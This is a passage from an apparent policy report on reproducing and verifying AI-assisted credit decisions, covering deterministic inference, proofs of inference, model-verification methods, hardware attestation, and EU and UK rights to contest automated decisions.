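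Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for three kinds of operation that involve long sums, including attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. To combine 1,000 earlier tokens, standard software might use four blocks of 250 on a quiet server and fewer, larger blocks on a busy one. The new attention kernel fixes the block size at 256, so it always splits the 1,000 tokens into three full blocks and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

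The lab measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. A server with one graphics processor took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. Improvements to the attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, which is 62% longer than with the standard software. The lab gave no timings for the larger model that produced the 80 distinct answers.

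The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, adopted these kernels within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with its two faster attention programs, also on Qwen3-8B. In 50 trials of each test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode only one. LMSYS still described deterministic inference as "significantly slower" and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

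### Writing fast and checking afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that nobody will need to repeat. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A server handling ten ordinary requests generated 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode applied to the whole batch, and output fell to 415 tokens per second, a loss the paper puts at 56%.

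LLM-42, released in January 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, lets the model generate text at full speed and then checks it. Suppose the model is explaining the applicant's label and has just produced the words "salary", "stops" and "in".

1. The software holds these words back and has the same model process them again as a group. It always checks the same number of tokens, padding with dummy tokens if necessary, so the order of addition never changes.
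2. The check confirms "salary" but produces "pauses" where the fast run had "stops".
3. The software keeps "salary", replaces "stops" with "pauses" and discards "in", which the model had chosen after reading the wrong word.
4. It also replaces the model's stored calculations for those words with the ones from the check, because small differences there could affect later words.
5. The model continues at full speed from "pauses".

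Checking a group of tokens is much faster than generating them one by one, and more than half of requests had no mismatches to correct. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than an ordinary server. Customers can choose, request by request, whether the answer must be repeatable, so a bank could use the option for loan decisions and leave it off for marketing emails.

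The 56% loss comes from a single small test. In eight wider tests, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. Even when every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was faster than that mode in seven of the eight tests and 6% slower in the other. However, the LLM-42 prototype briefly pauses all other requests during each check. Reusing earlier work when several requests begin with the same long text is a common way to save money, but the prototype can't do this.

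Other systems use standard kernels but control the batches those kernels receive. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model generates its output. BlockLock gives the protected request a slot of fixed size, whatever the other requests contain. Qi and colleagues report that one version added less than 1% to response times compared with ordinary batching in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. To repeat an answer, the operator must reuse the same batch size and layout.

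Estimates of what batch-invariant kernels cost vary widely:

| Measured by | Model | Cost of batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | 62% more time |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24% to 36% less output per second, and 56% less in the test with 11 requests |
| Zhao and colleagues | Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B | Up to 74% less output per second |

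The figures in the table cannot be compared directly because some measure added time and others measure lost output. A job that takes 62% longer produces 38% less per second, while one that produces 74% less per second takes almost four times as long. The teams also used different hardware and workloads, and the last two teams were each promoting an alternative.

Even the highest figure would be affordable for a single loan. If the vendor pays two cents to have an applicant's statements read, quadrupling that adds six cents to the cost of deciding on a $15,000 loan. The model company has more reason to object, because its servers handle many customers' requests together and most of those customers don't need exact repetition. That makes selective methods such as LLM-42 more promising for shared services.

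### What a bank can get in late 2026

A bank or vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can switch on a deterministic mode. vLLM, a widely used open-source program, has one that works on certain Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta feature, warns that it may reduce performance and lists the models its developers have tested it on.

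Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores from vLLM and SGLang bit by bit. On Llama 3.1, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every test. On Gemma 3, which isn't on vLLM's list, the deterministic modes of both programs produced mismatches in every type of test. When SGLang ran Llama 3.1 with one of its attention programs, its scores for tokens written one at a time matched the scores for the same tokens read as a block in only 3 of 384 comparisons. Many such differences would never change a word of the output, but anyone who needs identical bits has to test the exact combination of model and software they use.

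Qin and colleagues also built their own program, Vosti, with computer-checked proofs that batching and the reuse of earlier work don't affect the scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti currently runs on only one graphics processor at a time, which rules out the largest models, and it is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

Customers who rent a model over the internet get weaker assurances. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a "seed" setting for the random draw but promised only a "best effort" at repeating outputs. Each answer also included a fingerprint of the server configuration, which OpenAI expected to change a few times a year. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match.

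These tools seem to be disappearing. OpenAI's reference pages mark the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on it. A user on OpenAI's forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the seed is deprecated too and that the newer Responses interface doesn't have one. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7, like Claude 5 Sonnet, ignores the temperature setting.

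LangChain's documentation also describes the seed for Google's models as best effort. Cohere goes further and says that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but adds that "under-the-hood updates to the model may invalidate the seed". The loan vendor might therefore get identical answers throughout April and different ones in December, without having changed anything itself.

### Changed hardware and retired models

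All these methods assume that the computer system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues do not guarantee identical results across different processors, kernel versions, number formats or ways of dividing a model among several processors. Qin and colleagues add compiler versions to this list, because the compiler, which translates a kernel into machine instructions, can also affect the rounding. A vendor that wants to repeat an April decision in December has to keep a copy of the April software and a working processor of the same type, and its log should identify both.

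A rerun also requires the model to still be available, and cloud providers often guarantee only a minimum lifetime. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists 16 April 2026 as the model's launch date on Amazon's cloud and 16 April 2027 as the earliest date it could be withdrawn. Because the guaranteed period starts at launch, later loan applicants have less of it left. An applicant the bank refused on launch day would have a year in which a rerun was possible, but one refused in mid-January 2027 could count on only three months, though Amazon may keep the model for longer.

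Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights keeps a later rerun possible, since nobody can recover deleted weights from a log. But an exact rerun also requires the old serving software, suitable hardware and staff who can operate them, and the commitment covers none of these. The applicant would also need a way to make the company do the rerun. A contract could, for example, require the model company to rerun disputed decisions for seven years at a fixed price. A regulator or court might also order a rerun, but only if the company could still do it.

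A vendor that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy. The large Qwen model has 235 billion weights, which take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary disk. Keeping a server that can run such a model is much more expensive, but the vendor could rent one when a dispute arises, if the right processors are still available. A vendor choosing between a rented model and an open-weight one should therefore weigh quality and price against the ability to reconstruct its decisions years later.

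### Changing sources and live environments

A repeatable model gives the same answer only when it receives the same input, and the input often includes material the user never sees. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) identifies several sources of variation that a seed does not control, including the documents and memory that the software adds to a request, the rules for interpreting the model's answer, and the responses of outside tools.

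Suppose the lending software also looks up the applicant's employer in a public company register. In April the register lists the employer as active, and in September the company closes. A rerun in December would retrieve the new entry and might refuse her for a reason that didn't exist at the time of the decision. To avoid this, the vendor has to save the April entry itself, not just a link to the register, and supply it again during the rerun.

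An agent's output is harder to repeat because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service agent that can look up an account, issue a refund or pass the case to a person. If someone reran the agent on the live system, the account might have changed, and the agent might issue a second refund. Safe replay requires a test environment in which software returns the recorded result of each action without carrying it out.

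Recorded results work well as long as the agent takes the same steps as before, which is another reason to want a repeatable model. They work less well for testing a correction. If a reviewer restores the applicant's four missing pages and the agent now asks the tax office to confirm a second income, there is no recorded answer, because the agent didn't ask this in April. The reviewer can find out what the agent would have asked, but not what the decision would have been, unless someone can establish what the tax office would have said in April.

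### Does forced repetition hide uncertainty?

Joshi and colleagues oppose making determinism the default. They argue that a language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and that reducing this range to one answer hides the model's uncertainty. They report that tests with a single deterministic answer underestimate both what models can do and how often they fail. Models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the researchers reworded or reordered the prompts. Some dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers collected many answers to each prompt.

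In the loan case, if the vendor stores the seed from April, every rerun will return "irregular", and a reviewer might conclude that the model was certain, even though it gave "stable" a probability of 73%. The same problem affects testing before release. Suppose a model mislabels teachers' statements in one random draw out of 200. A test at temperature zero would never reveal the error, while 200 runs with different seeds would have a 63% chance of revealing it. If the bank always used temperature zero, this error would never reach a customer, but the model might still change its answer when the pages of a statement arrived in a different order.

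Much of the objection is to relying on one answer, which exact repetition doesn't require. SGLang and vLLM can both repeat random draws at temperatures above zero. A reviewer can use the April seed to confirm the logged label, then try a hundred other seeds to see how often the label changes. Anyone who repeats this with the same seeds on the same system will get the same hundred labels, so the bank and the applicant's expert can argue about what the labels mean without disputing the count.

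Gond and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They accept that variety is useful in creative work and, citing Joshi and colleagues, say that forcing determinism on every request can be harmful. LLM-42 is meant to avoid this by leaving determinism off unless a customer asks for it. The bank would have to ask before making each decision, and because it can't know in April which refusals people will dispute in December, it would need to turn the option on for every loan application.

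### A repeatable error is still an error

Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic. Likewise, in the rounding example, a batch-invariant kernel that always added from left to right would return 1,230 every time, although the exact answer is 1,242 and adding in pairs comes closer. In a near-tie between "stable" and "irregular", such a kernel would make the label consistent but no better justified.

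A hundred identical reruns would not prove that a bank was right, because the teacher with no summer pay would get the label "irregular" every time. Repetition does make this kind of error easier to investigate. The reviewer can spread the same yearly salary over twelve months, leave everything else alone and see whether the label changes. If it does, the unpaid months caused the "irregular" label.

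## Can an outsider check which model and which rules produced a decision?

Suppose the vendor's log lists gpt-5-2025-08-07 as the model that read the loan applicant's statements. A hash chain can show that nobody has altered the entry since, but the vendor could have recorded one model and used another. Signing the entry doesn't help either, because the signature comes from the company under suspicion (Song 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

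Companies have a financial reason to cheat. Song lists ways to save money that customers would struggle to notice, such as switching to a smaller model when servers are busy, cutting the model's reasoning short or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Honest companies also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that degraded its answers for weeks before anyone detected it, and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users today cannot check which model answered them, and that the text alone is not a reliable guide.

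### Committing to a rule before the draw

A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes a secret without revealing it, so its owner can't change the secret before disclosing it. Kroll and colleagues' proposal for procedural regularity relies on such commitments. To see how they work, suppose ten applicants, numbered 0 to 9, compete for one visa in a simplified version of the US diversity visa lottery.

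1. The agency closes the list of applicants. It publishes a hash of the list and a hash of the program that will pick the winner.
2. It chooses a secret number, 4,718, attaches a long random value and publishes the hash of the two together.
3. Someone outside the agency draws another number in public, 2,650.
4. The agency reveals 4,718 and the random value. The program adds the two numbers to get 7,368 and takes the last digit, so applicant 8 wins.
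5. Anyone can recompute the hashes and the sum.

The random value stops outsiders from finding the secret early by hashing all 10,000 four-digit numbers. Without the public draw, the agency could pick a secret that made its favourite win, because it already knew the list. The person who draws the public number can't steer the result either, unless the agency shares its secret.

The agency could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the winner. If the refusal led to a new draw, the agency would get a second chance, so it should deposit a copy of the number with a court beforehand.

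A bank can use the same method for its lending rule. In March it publishes a hash of the scoring model, the instructions and the 0.80 threshold, again with a random value attached. If it reveals the threshold in December, the applicant can verify that the bank didn't raise it after seeing her file. But for her to check her score of 0.76, the bank would also have to reveal the scoring model, which the vendor wants to keep secret.

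### What a zero-knowledge proof shows and hides

A zero-knowledge proof would let the bank keep the model secret. It shows that some set of weights both matches the published commitment and produces this output from this input, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. The bank can hide the input in the same way, for instance from a journalist who wants to check the bank's decisions but has no right to see customers' statements.

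To create a proof, software first rewrites the model as a series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with lookup tables for the steps that don't fit this form. It then encodes all the intermediate results as polynomials. If even one step is wrong, the polynomial the bank supplies differs from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so a verifier who compares them at a point picked at random from 10³⁷ possibilities will almost certainly notice the difference, without redoing the calculation. Real systems are more complicated but rely on the same fact. Solberg (2026) puts the error probability of *Sable*, a proof system for language models, at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

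Language models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the batch. Solberg therefore defines a whole-number version of each model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, the two versions ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions in a test text. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a standard knowledge test.

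A bank that wants proofs of this kind must make its real decisions with the whole-number version. If it used the ordinary version and the two disagreed about a borderline applicant, an honest bank could not prove its own decision. Song's alternative checks a random sample of the steps in the original floating-point calculation, allowing for rounding. The current prototype needed 450 seconds of processor time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

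### How long proofs take

Proving times for language models have fallen quickly. Karvonen and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that such proofs were impractical, and cited an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. Two much faster systems, Sable and FlashProve, appeared a year later. Anthropic built FlashProve with outside cryptographers.

| System | Model | Measured proving time | Hides the weights? |
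|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per pass through the model | Yes |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds per token | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

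FlashProve and Sable each ran on one graphics processor. The rows measure different things, so ratios between them would be misleading. The 18-day estimate is based on a separate proof for every token, whereas Sable proves a whole text at once. In Solberg's fairer comparison, per weight and per token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

By default, a FlashProve proof processes the whole text but checks only the choice of the next token. That would suit a one-token label such as "stable", but not 800 words of reasoning. An optional mode checks every token against a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and its proofs still pass if the company cuts a reply short. Sable checks the sampling and the stopping point, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. A closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so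 Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

Proving an answer still takes much more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If reading the applicant's statements costs two cents, the total would be about two dollars even with an overhead of 95 times. A company that answers a billion questions a day couldn't prove every answer, but it could prove the disputed ones if it had committed to the model beforehand and kept the weights and inputs.

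The applicant would probably need help checking the proof. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core. FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at about 18.8 megabytes per request.

### A proposal for auditing credit scores

Scoring models are usually far smaller than language models, and proofs about them are already fast. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to audit software. In its main example, a financial institution has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model, without revealing the model.

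1. The institution commits to a bundle containing the model's weights, its settings and the lookup tables. Any later change to the bundle breaks the match with the commitment.
2. It commits to a set of approved inputs, using a Merkle tree.
3. It runs the model on one of these inputs and creates a proof that links the output to both commitments.
4. The auditor checks the proof and records the result as compliant or non-compliant.

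On a desktop computer, a credit model with 7,800 weights took 0.74 seconds to prove and 0.15 seconds to verify, and the proof was 21 kilobytes. An image-recognition model with 3.5 million weights took 7.8 seconds. The credit proof takes about 100,000 times as long as running the model, but only because the model runs in seven millionths of a second.

Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that rounding can change the model's results by up to one part in a thousand. An applicant with a score of 0.7996 could therefore fall on either side of the 0.80 threshold. The bank would need a more precise version of the model or a separate proof that the error is smaller.

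The proposal also has a "deployment integrity gap". A dishonest bank could commit to the approved model, use it for every audit and run a different one for customers. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. The gap is widest when the auditor chooses from a fixed set of test inputs. A proof about the applicant's own statements and the score in her refusal letter would be much harder to evade, because the committed model would have to produce that score.

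### Recomputing the answer

An outsider who has the weights can run the model herself instead of relying on a proof. If she can match the provider's hardware, software and batching, she can require identical output. Otherwise she has to distinguish harmless rounding differences from differences caused by a swapped or compressed model.

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR for this purpose. The provider supplies the prompt, the answer, the settings and the seed that fixed the random draws. The verifier feeds the prompt and the answer into a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the text again. At each position, she adds the random numbers produced by the seed to the model's scores and finds the token with the highest total. In honest runs, this token matches the provider's more than 98% of the time.

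When the tokens differ, the verifier measures the gap between their totals. Suppose the provider's answer contains "irregular", but in her run "irregular" has a total of 12.0 and "stable" has 12.1. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.1. If "stable" had 15.0, the gap of 3.0 would suggest that the provider used a different model, seed or setting. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest runs on different processors.

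The researchers tested three models on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. They deliberately made some runs faulty, for example by storing the weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the model less accurate. The next table shows the results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with false alarms limited to at most 1% of honest batches. A value of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 means guessing.

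| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | Compressed working memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Token-DiFR needs so many tokens because a slightly faulty model usually chooses the same token as the correct one. If each output is a one-word label, an auditor could use the method to check whether the vendor had used a compressed model for thousands of applicants, but could learn hardly anything about one applicant's decision. The method detected the small temperature change from a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched, but missed it when the honest runs came from several types of processor.

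Someone also has to decide which differences are harmless. One widely used program ran the correct model on the same type of processor, but its results differed from the reference about as much as those from a run with compressed working memory. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the program from the range they counted as honest, but a less strict auditor might have included it.

The researchers also tried the method on five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with what those companies advertised, while those for Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference. The test can show that a provider departs from a specification, but not why or whether the answers are any worse.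 The researchers set the temperature to zero to avoid needing a seed. A dishonest provider could run the proper model only for requests that look like such a test.

### Comparing the model's internal values

A verifier can learn more about which model produced a text from the model's internal values than from the text itself. In *TOPLOC* (January 2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues introduced a method in which the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer, along with their positions. These are packed into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens, so 800 words of reasoning need about nine kilobytes. The verifier runs the same text through the model and compares the resulting values with the provider's. Rounding changes the values slightly, but most of the largest ones stay in the same positions, whereas a different model produces a different list.

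In tests with three models and 400 prompts, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues found its single fixed threshold too loose to detect smaller changes such as compression. A threshold fitted to each model detected 4-bit weights from the same fingerprints within a few tokens. Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint method, did the same with 25% to 75% less data.

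A fingerprint shows that the model could have processed a text, but not that the model generated it. An employee could type the label "irregular" by hand, run the text through the correct model and produce a matching fingerprint. Token-DiFR would probably detect this if the model gave "stable" a much higher probability. But a provider that chooses the seed can try several until the model returns the label the provider wants, just as the visa agency could have tried several secret numbers. As in that case, the remedy is for the provider to commit to the seed in advance or let the customer contribute to it.

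All these methods require the weights. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun GPT-5. An auditor could rerun it if OpenAI granted access under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

### Checking a random sample

An auditor rarely needs to check every decision to catch a vendor that cheats repeatedly. Suppose a vendor decides 30,000 applications a year and secretly uses a cheaper model for 300 of them. If each decision has a 1% chance of being checked, the auditor checks about 300 decisions a year. The chance of missing every decision made by the cheaper model is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

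This assumes that a check always detects a deviation. If it detects only 60% of deviations, the probability falls to 84%. The probability also falls, to 3%, if the vendor cheats on only three applications. The vendor must commit to all its decisions before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could cheat only on the others.

Proving only a sample of outputs also saves time. When Scaramuzza and colleagues proved 1% of the outputs of a very small model, the average proving time fell from about 600 milliseconds per output to under six. A hash chain covered the rest, so the company couldn't alter them afterwards.

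Song samples within a single answer, checking 315 randomly chosen pieces of the computation. The number is so high because a dishonest provider could keep preparing new proofs until the random choice missed the faulty pieces. Even so, with the standard settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Limiting the skipped share to a tenth would require checking 2,073 pieces.

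A 1% sample gives the applicant weak protection, since the auditor will probably never look at her case. Sampling deters the vendor from cheating systematically, but she also needs a right to have her own decision checked.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

Some processors can report which software they are running, a feature called remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software it loads and signs the hashes with its key. The hashed software can include the model's weights. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. The chip can also encrypt its memory so the machine's owner can't read it.

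Attestation adds little computing time compared with proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite earlier studies in which image-recognition models took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as usual inside a protected area of an Intel processor. Attestation also works with the model's ordinary arithmetic, so nobody has to build a whole-number version of the model.

The outsider has to trust the chip maker instead. Anyone who obtains the maker's keys can sign a false report, and flaws in the chip can let an attacker read or change protected data. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the threats its H100 processors protect against. This exclusion is serious when the company under suspicion keeps the processor in its own building.

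An outsider must also know which hash to expect. According to noze, Google compares its machines with "internal reference values". This presumably lets Google notice tampering but gives a loan applicant nothing to compare. Anthropic published a related scheme with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025 and described it as an early sketch. In that scheme, a machine gets its decryption keys only if its software matches. For outside checks, a company would have to publish the hashes and let an auditor inspect the software behind them. Auditors want this because, as *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains, the results of an outside evaluation may no longer apply if the developer has since changed the model.

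### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost | What the company must disclose | Whom the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment, revealed later | Almost nothing | The rule and the seed, after the decision | Nobody, if the outsider can rerun the rule |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Under a second for a small credit model, and tens of times the normal computation for the newest language-model systems | The commitment, the proof and the output | The designers of the proof system and its software |
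| Recomputation | About one extra pass through the model for each answer checked | Weights, inputs, settings and usually the seed, at least to an auditor | The auditor, if the weights are secret |
| Trusted hardware | From 5% to about double the computing time in older tests | Hashes of the approved software, and the software itself to an auditor | The chip maker, whoever has physical access, and the auditor |

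In the loan case, a zero-knowledge proof suits the vendor's scoring model, which is small and secret. If the vendor uses an open-weight language model to read the statements, an auditor can recompute the labels. If the vendor uses another company's closed model, it depends on that company to provide proofs or attestation, or to give an auditor access.

Checking each model separately also doesn't show that the second model received what the first one returned. The model company could prove that its model returned "stable", while the vendor proves that its scoring model returned 0.76 when given "irregular". Both proofs would be valid. To expose the switch, both firms have to commit to the label that passed between them, and someone has to compare the two commitments.

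### Lawful rules and correct data

None of these methods can show that the committed rule was lawful. Suppose the bank's rule deducts 0.05 from the score of anyone who has taken parental leave. The bank can commit to the rule in March, apply it to everybody and prove each result, and a court might still find that the rule discriminates against women. The proof could even make the rule harder to discover, because it hides the weights from the people best placed to object. A regulator could demand a further proof, for example that changing the parental-leave entry never changes the score, but someone would first have to suspect that the entry affects the score.

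The methods also can't establish that the input was true. Scaramuzza and colleagues tie each proof to a set of approved inputs, which shows that nobody swapped the file after its approval, but not that the file was correct when it was approved. The applicant's own bank could sign her statements when it issues them, so that a lender couldn't drop pages or minus signs without invalidating the signature. But if her employer had paid her salary into the wrong account in February, the signed statement would still show a month without income, and she would need a person who could hear her explanation and change the result.

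## Can the ability to challenge a decision be built into software?

With suitable software, a bank can make sure every rejected applicant gets a notice, sees the data behind the decision and can request a rerun with corrected data. Software cannot give a reviewer the authority to lend or make the bank compensate someone for a wrong refusal. The table separates what software can do from what it cannot for each of the six things a successful challenge usually needs.

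| What the applicant needs | What software can guarantee | What only an institution can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No refusal becomes final until the system has sent the letter | A duty to tell her, in words she understands |
| Reasons | The letter includes the label, score and threshold from the log | A justification for the rule and the threshold |
| Access to the inputs | She can download the exact file that the software read | A decision on which trade secrets or other people's data to withhold |
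| Correction | She can replace a page and trigger a rerun | Someone to judge whether the new page is genuine and relevant |
| A reviewer | The appeal goes to someone who took no part in the refusal | Authority to change the outcome, with enough training and time |
| A remedy in time | The refusal or penalty has no effect until the appeal ends | Money, compensation and a willingness to reopen the case |

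Organisations often fail at the first steps of letting people challenge a decision, which are the easiest to automate. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports that some US states that used algorithms to make decisions did not tell people about them, explained them badly or gave too little information about how to appeal.

### Suspension, correction and review

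Suspending a decision works best for people who could lose something they already have. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly decides to stop paying someone $900 a month, and her appeal takes five months. If the software keeps paying until the appeal ends, she receives $4,500 that she would otherwise have had to do without. But if an appeal fails, the agency may have to recover the money from someone who has already spent it, and lawmakers have to decide who bears that risk. The loan applicant gains little from suspension, because she has no loan to keep.

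A rerun could help her more. If the old model still runs and restoring the four missing pages of her statements raises her score to 0.83, the software can approve the loan within minutes. But someone has to accept the pages as genuine first, or applicants could raise their scores with forged statements. A rerun also can't correct a bad rule.

A challenge also depends on the person who reviews it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends assessing a person's part in a decision by their authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Software can help with independence, for example by hiding the original score until the reviewer has recorded a view. It can do little about capacity. If a manager assigns one reviewer 80 appeals in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has only six minutes for each.

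*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations must keep assessing whether human control works, because ineffective oversight can make matters worse for the people affected. A bank could test its reviewers by occasionally slipping files with known errors into their work and counting how many errors they catch.

### What rights do people have?

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them in some cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person consents. The organisation must then give the person the right to obtain human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". According to Lyons and colleagues, official guidance treats this as a right to an internal review but does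 not specify how to conduct one.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that refused to tell a rejected loan applicant exactly how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA said the details were trade secrets and that lenders, not the agency, made the decisions. Had the court agreed, only the lender would have owed her an explanation, and it could not have given one because it didn't know how the score was calculated. In this report's loan case, the bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.80, so Article 22 probably applies even if a loan officer signs every refusal letter.

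The Court said more about explanations in 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not, because she could not be expected to understand it. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she can see.

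The ruling gives designers the fairly concrete task of saving enough information about each decision to show how changes to the data would have altered it. But an agency that chooses which changes to show can still pick flattering ones, the "explanation hacking" described earlier.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR may not, because it also applies when a person makes the decision using a high-risk system's output. It entitles the affected person to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a new decision. Someone who learns from the explanation that a bank made a mistake therefore needs another law or the bank's own procedure to get it corrected.

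The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old rule prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new one generally permits them but keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still inform people about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. This shifts the protection from preventing automated decisions to correcting them afterwards, so it depends more on people appealing.

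### Where the EU's proposed changes stand

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The changes would make clear that a company can automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that automated decisions could then become the default in employment and credit.

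Member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop them. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position's main GDPR amendments without mentioning Article 22, so the changes may have stayed out. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only after Parliament agrees its own position, and *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments proposed there. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

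Another part of the Commission's proposal could matter as much to the loan applicant, because it could make it harder for her to get the evidence she needs to contest the decision. It would let organisations refuse, delay or charge for some requests for personal data, including, according to EDRi, requests that are not exclusively about data protection. She wants her file because she wants the loan, so the bank might object to her motive. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) gives the example of Uber drivers who used such requests to defend their rights as workers.

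### The Houston teachers' case

A US court considered a case in which teachers could not check the scores used to rate them. The Houston school district rated teachers partly with a statistical system that estimated how much each had improved students' test results. The software company SAS ran the system and kept its equations and source code secret. The district used the scores when deciding whose contracts to end, but did not verify them.

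The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed its claim about fair procedure to go to trial. Teachers had too little information to replicate their scores, so they could not tell whether they had lost their jobs because of a data-entry mistake or a programming fault. The judge wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm was incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy was to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secrets intact, and he did not order SAS to reveal them.

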